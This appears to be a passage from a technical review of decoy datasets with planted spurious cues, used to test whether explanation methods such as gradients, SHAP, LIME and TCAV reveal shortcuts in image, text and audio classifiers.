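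These experiments use fairly small and old models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses data for fine-tuning large language models, and its planted cue is a topic rather than a particular word. Reviews in the category "ambiance" have higher sentiment scores than the others, on a scale from 0 to 4. A topic can occur naturally in a review, but the words that express it are harder to mark, so this design is less convenient for scoring attribution methods.

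### Correlations that were already there

*UNMASK* (2026) found that a strong correlation between a word and the label doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on the word. Looking for a predictive word already in the original data is therefore not a reliable substitute for planting a decoy, though it may seem easier. In IMDB, for example, a group of harsh adjectives including "stupid" and "crap" appeared in 23% of the reviews and predicted the negative label with 84% precision. By the measures used for decoys, the group is a good candidate, with far higher coverage than "movie".

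*UNMASK* tested eight such patterns in a BERT model trained on IMDB and found that none had much influence. The predicted probability changed by 0.67 percentage points on average. For five patterns in SST, the average was 0.26 points.

The models may still rely on harsh adjectives despite these results. A long negative review usually contains plenty of other criticism, so the prediction may hardly change when one kind of word is missing. Words like "stupid" are also among the intended features, so relying on them wouldn't be a fault. Deleting counterexamples, as Idahl and colleagues did, makes a model more likely to rely on a cue unrelated to the task.

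### Choosing between insertion, replacement and deletion

The three ways of planting a word have different strengths:

| | Insertion | Replacement | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Often breaks it | Depends on the words; names usually fit, articles often don't | Stays intact |
| Visibility | High if the word appears in most sentences | Low for names, higher for mismatched pronouns | Very low in single sentences |
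| Coverage | Any level up to 100% | Limited to texts with a suitable word | Limited by how common the word already is |
| Matching test examples | The same sentence with the other decoy word, or none | The same sentence with the other word | Real sentences that the builder deleted |

Insertion gives the builder the most control over the experiment. Two versions of a sentence differ only in the decoy, so any change in the model's answer must come from it. As with the cut-out animals, the control model should train on sentences with the same words inserted at random, regardless of the label.

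Deletion is the best choice if people will read the examples, but it doesn't provide pairs of sentences that differ only in the decoy. The builder can make such pairs by changing "movie" to "film", which leaves the meaning almost unchanged. If the model relies on "movie", a negative sentence should get a lower positive score after the change. This works only if "film" is not linked to a label too, so the builder should check its productivity before using it.

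Low coverage also makes the decoy hard to find in a user study. If 3.3% of the sentences contain "movie", a person who sees 20 random sentences has about an even chance of never seeing the word. Researchers could show more sentences with "movie", but Idahl and colleagues point out that a real developer couldn't select them because they wouldn't know about the fault.

Replacing names is a good compromise for many purposes because it keeps the grammar intact, provides exact pairs for testing, and lets the builder choose any coverage up to the share of reviews that mention a person. The builder should try several pairs of names, as Eshuijs and colleagues did, because the result for a single pair may depend on what the model already associates with those two people.

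## Checking that the model relies on the decoy

To check whether a model has learned its decoy, Idahl and colleagues propose training one model on the decoy dataset and another on the original, then testing both on the original data. If the first model has learned the decoy, it should score "substantially lower" than the second. They set no threshold, because the size of the drop depends on the decoy.

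A drop in accuracy can have another cause, however. A network trained with a grey square in every image may do badly on plain digits because it relied on the squares, or because images without squares differ from all its training images. Nauta and colleagues had the reverse problem with their skin images, where pasting in patches worsened the performance of even a network trained without them.

The test can also miss a decoy that the model uses. Fewer than 3.3% of the instances contain the "movie" decoy, so a model that always followed it would lose at most about three points on the whole original test set.

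Testing on the original data removes some decoys but only makes others less predictive. The original digits have no squares, so that decoy is gone. The original film reviews contain "movie" in both positive and negative sentences, so the word is still there but no longer reliably predicts the label. A model can react differently to these two changes, so it is better to test them separately.

### Five test sets and the scores to expect

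A builder can make five versions of the same test set. The table gives the expected scores of two imaginary models on each version, for a task with ten equally common classes. One model uses only the decoy, and the other uses only the intended features and gets 96% right, as Ross and colleagues' network did on ordinary digits.

| Test set | What the inputs contain | Score using only the decoy | Score using only the intended features |
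|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | The decoy, pointing to the right label | 100% | 96% |
| Removed | No decoy | About 10% | 96% |
| Randomised | A decoy picked at random from the ten versions | 10% | 96% |
| Reversed | A decoy that always points to a wrong label | 0% | 96% |
| Alone | The decoy on an otherwise empty input | 100% | About 10% |

The score after removal is only approximate because the model has no cue left to use. It will probably predict the same class for every input, and so be right for one class in ten. In Decoy-MNIST, removing the patch leaves a black corner, and the darkest patch in training belonged to the digit 9, so a network that used only the corners might classify every image as a 9.

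Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, ran three of these tests on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own border colour. They tested the network with borders as in training, with no borders, and with borders around grey images. When the colour had matched the class in every training image, the network scored 10.2% on photographs without borders, as we would expect if it had learned only the colours.

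A high score on the decoy alone, as with Adebayo and colleagues' empty backgrounds, doesn't prove that the model relies on the decoy when the real object is also present. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the same birds and dogs and found that it could score highly on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone, and on both together. They concluded that we can't assume a correct explanation would highlight only the background. To see which cue the model follows when the two disagree, we need a test set in which the decoy is randomised or reversed.

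Looking inside the network has a similar limitation. *Cluster Paths* (2025) took a small network trained on images of cats and dogs with coloured patches and grouped images by the network's internal activations. The groups split almost entirely by patch colour, which shows that the network encoded the colour but not that it based its answers on it.

The expected scores also change if only one class has a decoy. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on animal photographs in which a red patch appeared only on sheep. The network classified a sheep without a patch as a cow, and its accuracy on sheep fell as the share of training images with the patch rose. In a ten-class task, a network that misclassified every sheep without a patch but did well on other animals would lose only about ten points of overall accuracy, so the builder should look at the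 accuracy for each class.

### How often the patch decides the answer

We can't directly compare Ross and colleagues' 55% accuracy on Decoy-MNIST with Rieger and colleagues' 0.2% on ColorMNIST, because the decoys were randomised in the first test set and reversed in the second.

A simple model puts both results on the same scale. Suppose that the decoy alone decides a share r of the answers and the intended features decide the rest. If m is the share of test images in which the decoy points to the right label, and a is the accuracy of the answers based on the intended features, then

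`score = m·r + a·(1 − r)`

For Decoy-MNIST, assume that the test shades are spread evenly over the ten values, so m = 0.10, and use the 96% from ordinary digits for a:

`0.10r + 0.96(1 − r) = 0.55`

This gives r = 0.41/0.86, or about 0.48, so the patch would determine nearly half of the answers. For ColorMNIST, m is 0, and if a is again 96%, r is above 0.99. On a reversed test set, the Decoy-MNIST network should score about 50% and the ColorMNIST network 0.2%. On a randomised test set, the Decoy-MNIST network should score 55% and the ColorMNIST network about 10%. Under this model, the networks do differ in how much they rely on the decoy, but the apparent size of the difference depends on the test.

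The estimate of 0.48 depends on several assumptions:

- Ross and colleagues describe the test shades only as random. If they had excluded the right shade, m would be 0 and r would be 0.43.
- The 96% comes from a network trained without patches. A network that can use patches has less reason to learn the digits well. If its answers based on digits were only 80% accurate, r would be 0.36, and at 70% it would be 0.25.
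- The model treats every answer as coming from one cue or the other. A real network adds up evidence from both, so a bright patch might prevail over a badly written 7 but not over a clear one. The value of r then describes this test set and is not a fixed property of the network.

The estimate doesn't require the network to read every shade correctly. In a randomised set with equally common digits, an answer based on the patch is right a tenth of the time even if the network mistakes one grey for the next. Misreading would matter in a reversed set, where it could accidentally produce the right answer.

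The builder can avoid most of these assumptions by recording which wrong answers the network gives. For test images in which the patch points to a wrong digit, the builder can count how often the network names the digit in the picture, the digit that goes with the patch, or neither. If the simple model is right, the shares should be about 50%, 48% and 2%. A network that was merely confused could also score 55% overall, but its wrong answers would be scattered over the other digits. Neighbouring shades need some care, since a network that confuses them may name the digit one step away from the one the patch indicates.

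A stricter version of the test shows the network the same digit ten times, once with each shade of patch. The answer stays the same if the network ignores the patch and changes with every shade if it uses only the patch. Because the handwriting is identical each time, a change in the answer can't be due to some images being harder than others.

### Telling reliance from confusion

Ross and colleagues also made a decoy dataset from tabular data, called Iris-Cancer. They took 50 tumours from each of two classes in a breast cancer dataset and added the measurements of an iris flower to each one, using a different species for each class. Every example has 30 tumour measurements and four flower measurements. The flowers have nothing to do with cancer, but their species predicts the diagnosis in this dataset.

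The network's accuracy on the test data averaged 92%, and it fell to 81% when the team removed the flower measurements from that data. Each test set had only about 33 examples, so the drop amounts to an average of fewer than four extra errors per set. But the team averaged over 350 random splits of the data into training and test sets, so a lucky split is unlikely to explain the drop.

The accuracy of a network that used only the flower measurements should have fallen to about 50%, so this one must also have learned something about tumours. But some of the drop may come from unusual input values rather than the loss of the flower measurements. A network with 34 inputs still has to receive some value in the four empty places, and no flower has a petal length of zero. The team also trained a network with an explanation penalty on the flower measurements. Its accuracy was almost the same with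 and without them, which shows that the tumour measurements are enough for good predictions. But because this network had learned to ignore the flower inputs, its results don't show how unusual values would affect the first network.

Shuffling the flower measurements among the test examples would be a better check. Every value would still come from a real flower, and only the link with the diagnosis would be lost.

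A control model helps measure how much accuracy is lost because the altered images are unfamiliar. Suppose that replacing the patches with random ones lowers the decoy model's accuracy from 99% to 70%, and that the same change lowers a control's accuracy from 96% to 90%. Six of the 29 points could then be due to the unfamiliar images, which leaves 23 for the decoy. This assumes that the unfamiliarity affects both models equally. A second control, trained on images with random patches, would help check this assumption.

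Test questions that don't involve the decoy can serve as another control, as in *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026). Belsare and colleagues trained two models of the same architecture to answer questions about coloured shapes on a grid, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one dataset, every red square was to the left of the blue circle, so a model could count all the red squares and ignore "left of". The other dataset, called pure, also had red squares elsewhere, so this shortcut gave too high a count.

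The model trained on the first dataset scored 100% on data of the same kind and 49% on the pure data. The 49% combines very different scores on different types of question. On questions that specified both colour and shape and involved two reference objects, such as "left of the blue circle and above the red square", the model scored 8%, and with three reference objects it scored 14%. But it still scored 100% on questions about colour and shape alone, such as whether there is any red circle. If it had failed because the pure grids looked unfamiliar, it should have done badly on those questions too.

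For comparison, the builder can also make a change of the same size that doesn't involve the decoy. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes such an experiment by DeGrave and colleagues on networks that diagnosed a viral infection from chest X-rays. The researchers swapped the small markers that indicate left and right between a positive and a negative image. This changed the network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the disturbance to the image can't explain the whole effect. Eshuijs and colleagues used random names as the same kind of comparison in film reviews.

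The paper also explains why such checks can fail on natural data. If the marker agreed with the diagnosis in every hospital that investigators could test, a network that relied on the marker would give the same answers as one that relied on the lungs. The builder of a decoy dataset can avoid this problem by creating images in which the cue and the diagnosis disagree.

The builder should also repeat training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Truong and Truong trained a network with four seeds on data in which the border colour matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy on photographs without borders averaged 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With only four runs, the average has a margin of error of almost four points. Repeated runs show whether the training setup reliably produces a model that uses its decoy. They don't verify any particular network,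 so researchers should also run the checks on whichever network they use to test explanations.

### When the ordinary score rises

A false cue can raise a model's score on data that contain the decoy, as it did slightly for the birds and dogs. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, planted coughs in IEMOCAP, a collection of emotional speech recorded in five sessions. They added one of 40 recorded coughs at a random point in each "happy" recording. They then trained a network on the first four sessions to distinguish happy, angry, sad and neutral speech, and tested it on the fifth.

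The AUC for "happy" was 0.761 for a network trained on the original recordings and 0.943 for the one trained on recordings with coughs. The happy recordings in the fifth session probably had coughs too. Bolaños and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they describe adding coughs to the happy recordings in the whole dataset, and it is hard to see why else the AUC would rise so much. The 0.943 was therefore probably measured on data with the same decoy as in training, and isn't evidence that the network had become better at recognising happiness.

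The rise is evidence that the network relies on the coughs, because the speech and the type of network were the same and only the coughs were new. It doesn't show how the network would score happy speech without a cough or angry speech with one. The builder could find out by adding coughs to the angry, sad and neutral recordings in the fifth session and leaving them out of the happy ones. A network that used only the coughs would then rank almost every happy recording below the others, and its AUC would be close to 0, not 0.5.

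The network may also still have been using speech when it scored an AUC of 0.943 with coughs. Detecting coughs perfectly would give an AUC of 1, so the network may have missed some coughs or combined them with other cues.

### A correlation in the data may have no effect on the model

Even a strong correlation in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a cue, as the harsh adjectives in film reviews showed. *UNMASK* also distinguished correlation from reliance, using pairs of sentences from MNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs contain many superficial cues, such as the word "never", which is associated with contradiction.

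Ravuru and Srivastava, who developed *UNMASK*, tested each cue in two steps. First, they collected sentence pairs that contained the cue but whose correct label was not the one associated with it, and checked whether the classifier chose the associated label more often than it did when the cue was absent. A higher rate could still be a coincidence, since sentences that contain "never" may differ from others in many ways. So they then had one language model rewrite the sentences to remove the cue without changing the relationship between them, had another check the result, and measured how much the classifier's probability for the associated label changed. They counted a cue as used only if removing it lowered that probability by more than a set amount and the change was statistically significant.

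BERT relied on nine of ten cues that strongly predicted a label, and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. The results were the same for three seeds. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, meaning that the odds of its associated label were ten times as high with the cue as without it. Neither model relied on this cue, possibly because such sentences often do contradict each other, so the models could reach the same answer from their meaning.

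BERT and RoBERTa differ, so someone who reuses a decoy dataset can't assume that a result for one architecture holds for another, even when both are trained on the same data.

In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 6 had not kept the correct label. Rewriting can also change the length or style of a sentence. When several cues appeared together, the method usually removed them all at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any single cue. Someone who plants a decoy usually has exact pairs already.

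The change in probability for each pair is worth recording along with the accuracy. If a misleading patch lowers the probability of the right digit from 99% to 60%, the patch has had an effect even though the answer stays the same.

### Labels that make the decoy necessary

Zhou and colleagues found a way to guarantee reliance by making the intended features less useful. They randomly changed some of the labels, then planted a cue that matched the new labels. In a task with two classes, let q be the probability that an example keeps its original label. A model that doesn't use the cue can then have an expected accuracy of at most

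`max(q, 1 − q)`

If q is 0.5, each label is effectively a coin toss, as in Filippova and Ebert's added examples, so any model that scores well above 50% must be using the cue.

On a small test set, a model can score above chance by luck. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of bird species, with 100 test images per species. If those 200 images are labelled by coin toss, a model that ignores the cue would get 60% or more right about three times in a thousand, and its chance of getting 95% right is negligible.

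They trained 100 networks this way, each on a pair of similar-looking species such as two kinds of tern. They added a watermark to the images that now had the positive label, or changed their blur, brightness, hue or noise, and left the other images alone. Only 70% of the networks reached a test accuracy above 95%, even though the planted cue was the only useful one. The guarantee therefore applies only to networks that pass this threshold.

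Beer reviews gave similar results. The team assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. Their models scored over 97%, which they could do only by using the articles.

When q is between 0.5 and 1, the bird still partly predicts the label, so the network may learn to use it. If q is 0.8, a network that ignores the watermark can get at most 80% right, so one that scores 95% must get at least 15 points of its accuracy from the watermark. The bird could still determine many of its other answers, and we can't tell how many from the accuracy alone. At q = 1, the labels are unchanged, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses the watermark at all.

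This method makes the data less natural in a way that isn't visible in any single image or review. Zhou and colleagues call their datasets semi-natural because they add artificial changes to real photographs and texts. They suggest using generative models to make the planted features look more realistic, though this would not make the labels realistic. When q is 0.5, about half of the common terns are labeled as another species, and a network that reproduces these labels perfectly misidentifies half of the birds.

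Such a network's answers are right only according to labels that no longer describe the content, so it is not really right for the wrong reasons. Anyone who could recognise the birds would notice the errors without an explanation. The method therefore suits automatic tests of attribution methods much better than studies with people. For a user study, the builder should keep the true labels, even though only tests such as the randomised and reversed sets can then show how much the model relies on the decoy.

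### Reliance can change during training

Checking a network once may not be enough if training continues afterwards. Truong and Truong argue that networks often learn a shortcut first and abandon it later. In their theory, the solution that uses the shortcut has larger weights than the one that uses the intended features. Weight decay gradually shrinks the weights and pushes the network from the first solution to the second. They predict that the time this takes is proportional to

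`(1/γ) · log(V_shortcut / V_intended)`

where γ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights, and each V is the sum of the squared weights for that solution. Stronger weight decay should make the change happen sooner, although too much of it prevents the network from learning at all.

The experiments with coloured borders only partly support this. The predicted relationship between weight decay and the delay did not hold. In a small network, accuracy on photographs without borders was 58–69% with weak weight decay and 55–58% with moderate weight decay, although in theory weak decay should leave the network more dependent on the border. An 18-layer residual network without normalisation fitted the theory better, scoring 60.0% with weak decay, 69.8% with moderate decay and 49.5% with strong decay. The paper is also inconsistent about a central assumption, describing the shortcut solution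 as having larger weights in one passage and smaller weights in another.

There is clearer evidence that a more reliable decoy is harder for a model to stop using. The table shows how the small network's results changed with the share of training images whose border matched the class. Reliance is the paper's own measure, with a maximum of 1.

| Border matches the class | Accuracy without borders | Reliance on the border |
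|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 10.2% | 1.0 |

The two measures do not always change together. Between 80% and 95%, accuracy without borders fell by 16 points while the reliance score stayed at 0.7. How much the network seems to have changed therefore depends on which measure a builder reports.

The type of network also made a large difference. When the border matched the class 95% of the time, versions of the residual network scored between 50.5% and 78.1% on photographs without borders, depending on how they normalised the signals between layers. Some of this spread could come from differences in how well the versions recognise objects in general. Training each version on photographs without borders would show how much.

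With a partial decoy, the builder can run the randomised and reversed tests every few epochs and save a copy of the network each time. If reliance on the decoy falls late in training, an earlier copy may be better for testing explanations. The control should then come from the same epoch, so that both networks have had equal time to learn the intended features.

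## Testing whether explanations reveal the decoy

Once a model has passed these checks, researchers can use it to test explanation methods. They apply an attribution method to inputs that contain the decoy and compare the parts it highlights with the mask the builder saved. This test is fairly easy because the scorer already knows what to look for. A developer inspecting an ordinary model has to notice a false cue without knowing what it is or whether there is one.

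### Fifteen methods on birds and dogs

Adebayo and colleagues scored 15 attribution methods on their birds-and-dogs network, using 190 pictures with the planted backgrounds. They used the structural similarity index to compare each heatmap with two reference maps:

- The plain mask is white over the whole background and black over the animal.
- The weighted mask multiplies the plain mask by the heatmap that the same method produces for the background without an animal.

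On the weighted mask, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the team concluded that the methods identify the false background. The scores on the plain mask support this conclusion less well, though the team reports "similar evidence" there. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two, SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad, scored only 0.063 and 0.075. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, had the highest score on the weighted mask.

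The way the index works probably explains this contradiction. It compares two pictures one small window at a time and averages the results. For each window,

`SSIM = (2·m₁·m₂ + c₁)(2·s₁₂ + c₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + c₁)(v₁ + v₂ + c₂))`

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, v₁ and v₂ are their variances, s₁₂ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Two black windows score 1, while a black window and a white one score about 0.0001 with the usual constants.

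Squaring makes small values much smaller, so SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad tend to produce a few bright dots on a dark map. Even if every dot is in the background, such a map looks very different from a mask that is white over the whole background. The weighted mask for the same method is also mostly dark, so the two match almost everywhere. Squaring a SmoothGrad map doesn't change which pixels rank highest if signs are ignored, but it lowered the score on the plain mask from 0.63 to 0.063 and raised the score on the weighted mask from 0.83 to 0.89. The scores therefore depend both on a heatmap's contrast and on where its highlights are.

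Another problem is that the weighted mask comes partly from the method under test. A high score shows that the method treats the background similarly with and without the animal, but not that its explanation of the background is correct. A program that only traced edges would draw the same bamboo stalks in both cases and could score well without using any information about the network. Guided backpropagation behaves somewhat like this, since randomising a network's upper layers hardly changes the maps it produces. It scored 0.82 on the weighted mask and 0.58 on the plain one, while the ordinary gradient scored 0.83 and 0.62, so the test barely separates a method that ignores much of the network from one that doesn't.

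As a baseline, Adebayo and colleagues scored maps of random noise, which came out near zero. Almost any map with recognisable shapes would score higher. A better baseline is the same method's map of the same picture for a control model. If the control's maps also score 0.8, that score is little evidence that the tested model relies on the background.

### Ranking methods on planted words

Text is easier to score, because each method ranks the words and the builder can check where the planted ones rank. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues at Google planted made-up words in reviews and comments, and used two measures for their single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair shortcuts. Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the list you have to go, on average, to find all of the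 shortcut's tokens. If a method ranks the two tokens of a shortcut 1st and 26th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 26.

The table gives precision for the sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
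| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list. The first method squares the numbers in the gradient, adds them up, and takes the square root. The second multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the token's representation and adds up the results.

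Gradient length was the best method for BERT on all three shortcuts, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in the two longer ones. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. For the LSTM, integrated gradients worked best on the token in context, and gradient times input worked best on the ordered pair. Longer texts made the task harder. When the LSTM was tested with the token in context, the precision of gradient times input fell from 0.76 to 0.35 on the IMDB reviews.

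The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered precision on the single-token shortcut from 0.99 to about 0.4, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Integrated gradients depend on the neutral input they start from. For BERT's single-token shortcut in IMDB, precision was 0.99 with an input of mask tokens, 0.59 with all zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens.

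Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged the gradient, found single-token shortcuts in the same treebank only 12–13% of the time. But averaging still gave Bastings and colleagues a precision of about 0.4, so the two experiments must have differed in other ways too.

These results also bear on the "eastwood" example, in which four methods disagreed about one word. The model was BERT, and gradient length ranked the word highest. Given that method's record on BERT, the word probably mattered, although gradient length can't show which label the word made more likely. The evidence is limited, because each figure comes from a single training run, and a method that finds invented tokens may do less well on a real name.

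Using precision also assumes that the reader of the ranking knows how many tokens to look for. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other far down, a developer would find only half of the rule.

### When the examiner does not know the decoy

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim tested whether explanations reveal a decoy when the examiner doesn't already know about it. They planted three decoys: a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. Each decoy was associated with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty.

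To verify reliance, the team took images without the decoy that the model f had not assigned to the decoy's class j. They then added the decoy and calculated

`spurious score = P(f(x with decoy) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)`

A model counted as relying on the decoy if its score was above 0.85. For the hospital tag, this means adding the tag to 1,000 X-rays that the model had placed in older age groups would have to move more than 850 of them to the pre-puberty group.

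The team compared heatmaps from decoy and normal models, again using the structural similarity index. The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Bone age, decoy model | Bone age, normal model | Knee, decoy model | Knee, normal model | Dogs, decoy model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
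| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The team concluded that attribution methods detect tags and stripes when the examiner knows about them, but detect blur poorly. The team also warned of false alarms, because the methods seemed to highlight the tag even in models that didn't use it.

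The difference between each pair of columns is more informative than either score alone, because it shows how much the map depends on the model's reliance on the tag. This difference is never more than 0.21. For dog breeds, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the reference more closely than the decoy model's did, so an examiner who relied on these scores would have suspected the wrong model. Some of the false alarms may come from the index itself. A map that highlights only a tag is mostly black, so any dark heatmap with a few bright spots will resemble it, wherever the spots are.

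The team compared the two models' maps of images without the decoy, to imitate an examiner who doesn't know about it. They reasoned that if the maps looked alike, nothing would warn the examiner. For bone age, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. By the team's rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps differed. Their conclusion that the methods fail to reveal an unknown decoy is still reasonable, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image and a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison. But to establish it from these figures, we would also need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

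The team's other explanation methods had similar limits. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the examiner listed them as concepts to test, but it missed the blur. If the list contained only medical concepts, the team could not tell the decoy model from the normal one. TCAV did seem less prone to false alarms. When the model relied on the decoy, influence functions ranked more training images containing it near the top, but only if the examiner had chosen a test image that also contained it.

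In the follow-up study of 200 people, participants who were warned about a possible false cue and used TCAV rated the decoy model 2 and the normal model 3. Those who used SmoothGrad rated them 3 and 4, the same gap, so TCAV may just have made people more suspicious of both models. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the decoy model 4 and the normal model 3.

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) are more confident about attribution. In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, they describe detecting shortcuts with such methods as "well established". They planted watermarks in every training image of the digit 6 and scored each component of an explanation by how much it overlapped with a mask of the watermark. Scoring with a mask assumes that someone already knows where the fault is, so their results don't conflict with the findings on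 unknown decoys.

### How many explanations to read

An examiner also has to see examples that contain the decoy. Idahl and colleagues point out that most evaluations avoid this problem because either every instance contains the decoy or the researchers show only those that do. They call it an efficiency problem because it concerns how quickly someone can find a bug, not just whether the explanation reveals it.

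Their "movie" decoy occurs in fewer than 3.3% of instances. If an examiner draws n instances at random and each has a 3.3% chance of containing the word, the chance of seeing it at least once is

`1 − (1 − 0.033)ⁿ = 1 − 0.967ⁿ`

For an even chance, 0.967ⁿ has to fall to 0.5:

`n = ln 0.5 / ln 0.967 = 20.7`

The examiner therefore needs 21 instances. For a 95% chance, the calculation is

`n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.967 = 89.3`

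which means 90 instances. These are minimum figures, because the true share is below 3.3%.

Seeing the decoy once may not be enough, since a single highlighted "movie" could look like an accident. The examiner would need about 190 instances for a 95% chance of seeing three examples. A less accurate explanation method also raises the number of instances needed. Integrated gradients ranked BERT's single planted token first in 71% of sentences from the treebank. At that rate, the examiner would need about 127 instances instead of 90 for a 95% chance of seeing the decoy ranked first at least once.

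Choosing better which explanations to examine can reduce this work. Submodular pick chooses a small set of instances whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. Spectral relevance clustering groups similar heatmaps so that the examiner can look at a few from each group. Idahl and colleagues consider such summaries promising. For text, a simple version would average each word's score over all the sentences that contain it. "Movie" might then rank near the top among words of praise, where it would look out of place.

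### Four ways to set up the evaluation

Idahl and colleagues found four set-ups in earlier work:

- Identify and trust: people see the predictions and explanations of a model with a bug, while a control group sees only the predictions. The researchers measure whether people find the wrong reason and whether they would trust the model.
- Model comparison: people see explanations for two models with similar validation scores, only one of which has a bug. The measure is how often they choose the other one.
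- Identify and improve: people also suggest which input features to remove, or mark errors in the explanations. The researchers retrain or edit the model and measure how much its test performance improves.
- Data contamination: the researchers put a bug in some of the training examples, and explanations that point to training examples should help people find them. The measure is how many they find and how much the model improves once they have corrected the labels.

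Model comparison has the clearest baseline, since guessing is right half the time. But people doing the comparison are told that one model is better, which a developer with a single model wouldn't know. "Identify and improve" is closer to real debugging, but its result depends on both the repair and the explanation. It also requires test data where the decoy no longer predicts the label, since otherwise removing the decoy could make the model look worse.

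In all four set-ups, researchers can choose instances at random so that the test includes the effort of searching for the problem. They can also report how many instances people examined before noticing it.

### Simulated examiners

Studies with people are expensive, so most test only a few explanation methods. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed screening the methods first with a program in place of the human examiner. They drew many samples from a dataset of adults' incomes and trained a model on each. In some samples, they introduced a bug by changing the age of 10% of people earning more than $50,000 to the average, 38. This works much like a decoy, because being exactly 38 becomes a sign of a high income.

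The program learned from labelled examples to tell whether a model had the bug, using a set of data points with that model's predictions and explanations. Chen and colleagues then gave the same task to people recruited online, in groups of 20. Each person judged 15 models with feedback and another 15 without. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features according to their contributions. A GAM, or generalised additive model, adds up a separate effect for each feature, and the examiner sees those effects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the number of data points the examiner saw for each model.

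| What the examiner saw | Program, 1 point | Program, 10 points | Program, 100 points | Program, 1,000 points | People, 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2 | 84 | 99.8 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 64.8 | 87.7 | 100 | 100 | 64.4 |
| LIME | 55.2 | 56.9 | 64.5 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| Predictions only | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The program and the people did best with the same two methods, which supports using the program for screening. With 1,000 SHAP explanations, shown to people as scatter plots, the program was always right and people were right about two-thirds of the time, so the explanations contained the necessary information but many people couldn't extract it. When the program also fails, as it often did with LIME, a better display is unlikely to help much. The results for smaller sets also show the efficiency problem, since a single explanation was almost useless.

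However, the program was trained on models with this bug, so it had already learned what kind of fault to look for. Training it on one bug and testing it on another would be closer to a developer's situation. Chen and colleagues caution that its accuracy does not predict how well people will do, and they intend it for choosing methods before a user study.

### Looking for the decoy in the training data

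Ordinary attribution methods can't highlight a cue that is missing from the input. Bacha and George examined such a case in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, using the network trained with red squares only on sheep. When the network classified a sheep without the square as a cow, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. This is not necessarily an error, since the sheep was the main thing in the picture, but it doesn't indicate that the network relied on the red square to identify sheep.

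Their method looks for the answer in the training images instead. It first calculates how each image would change the network's weights in training and compares the direction of the change for a test image and a training image:

`S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))`

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. If S is close to 1, a small change to the weights that reduces the error on the training image also reduces it on the test image. The method measures how sensitive S is to each pixel of the training image and draws the result as a heatmap.

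For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square. When Bacha and George increased the share of training images with the square, the method gave the square more weight. They also tried influence functions, which worked less well because they tend to pick the same unusual training images for many test images.

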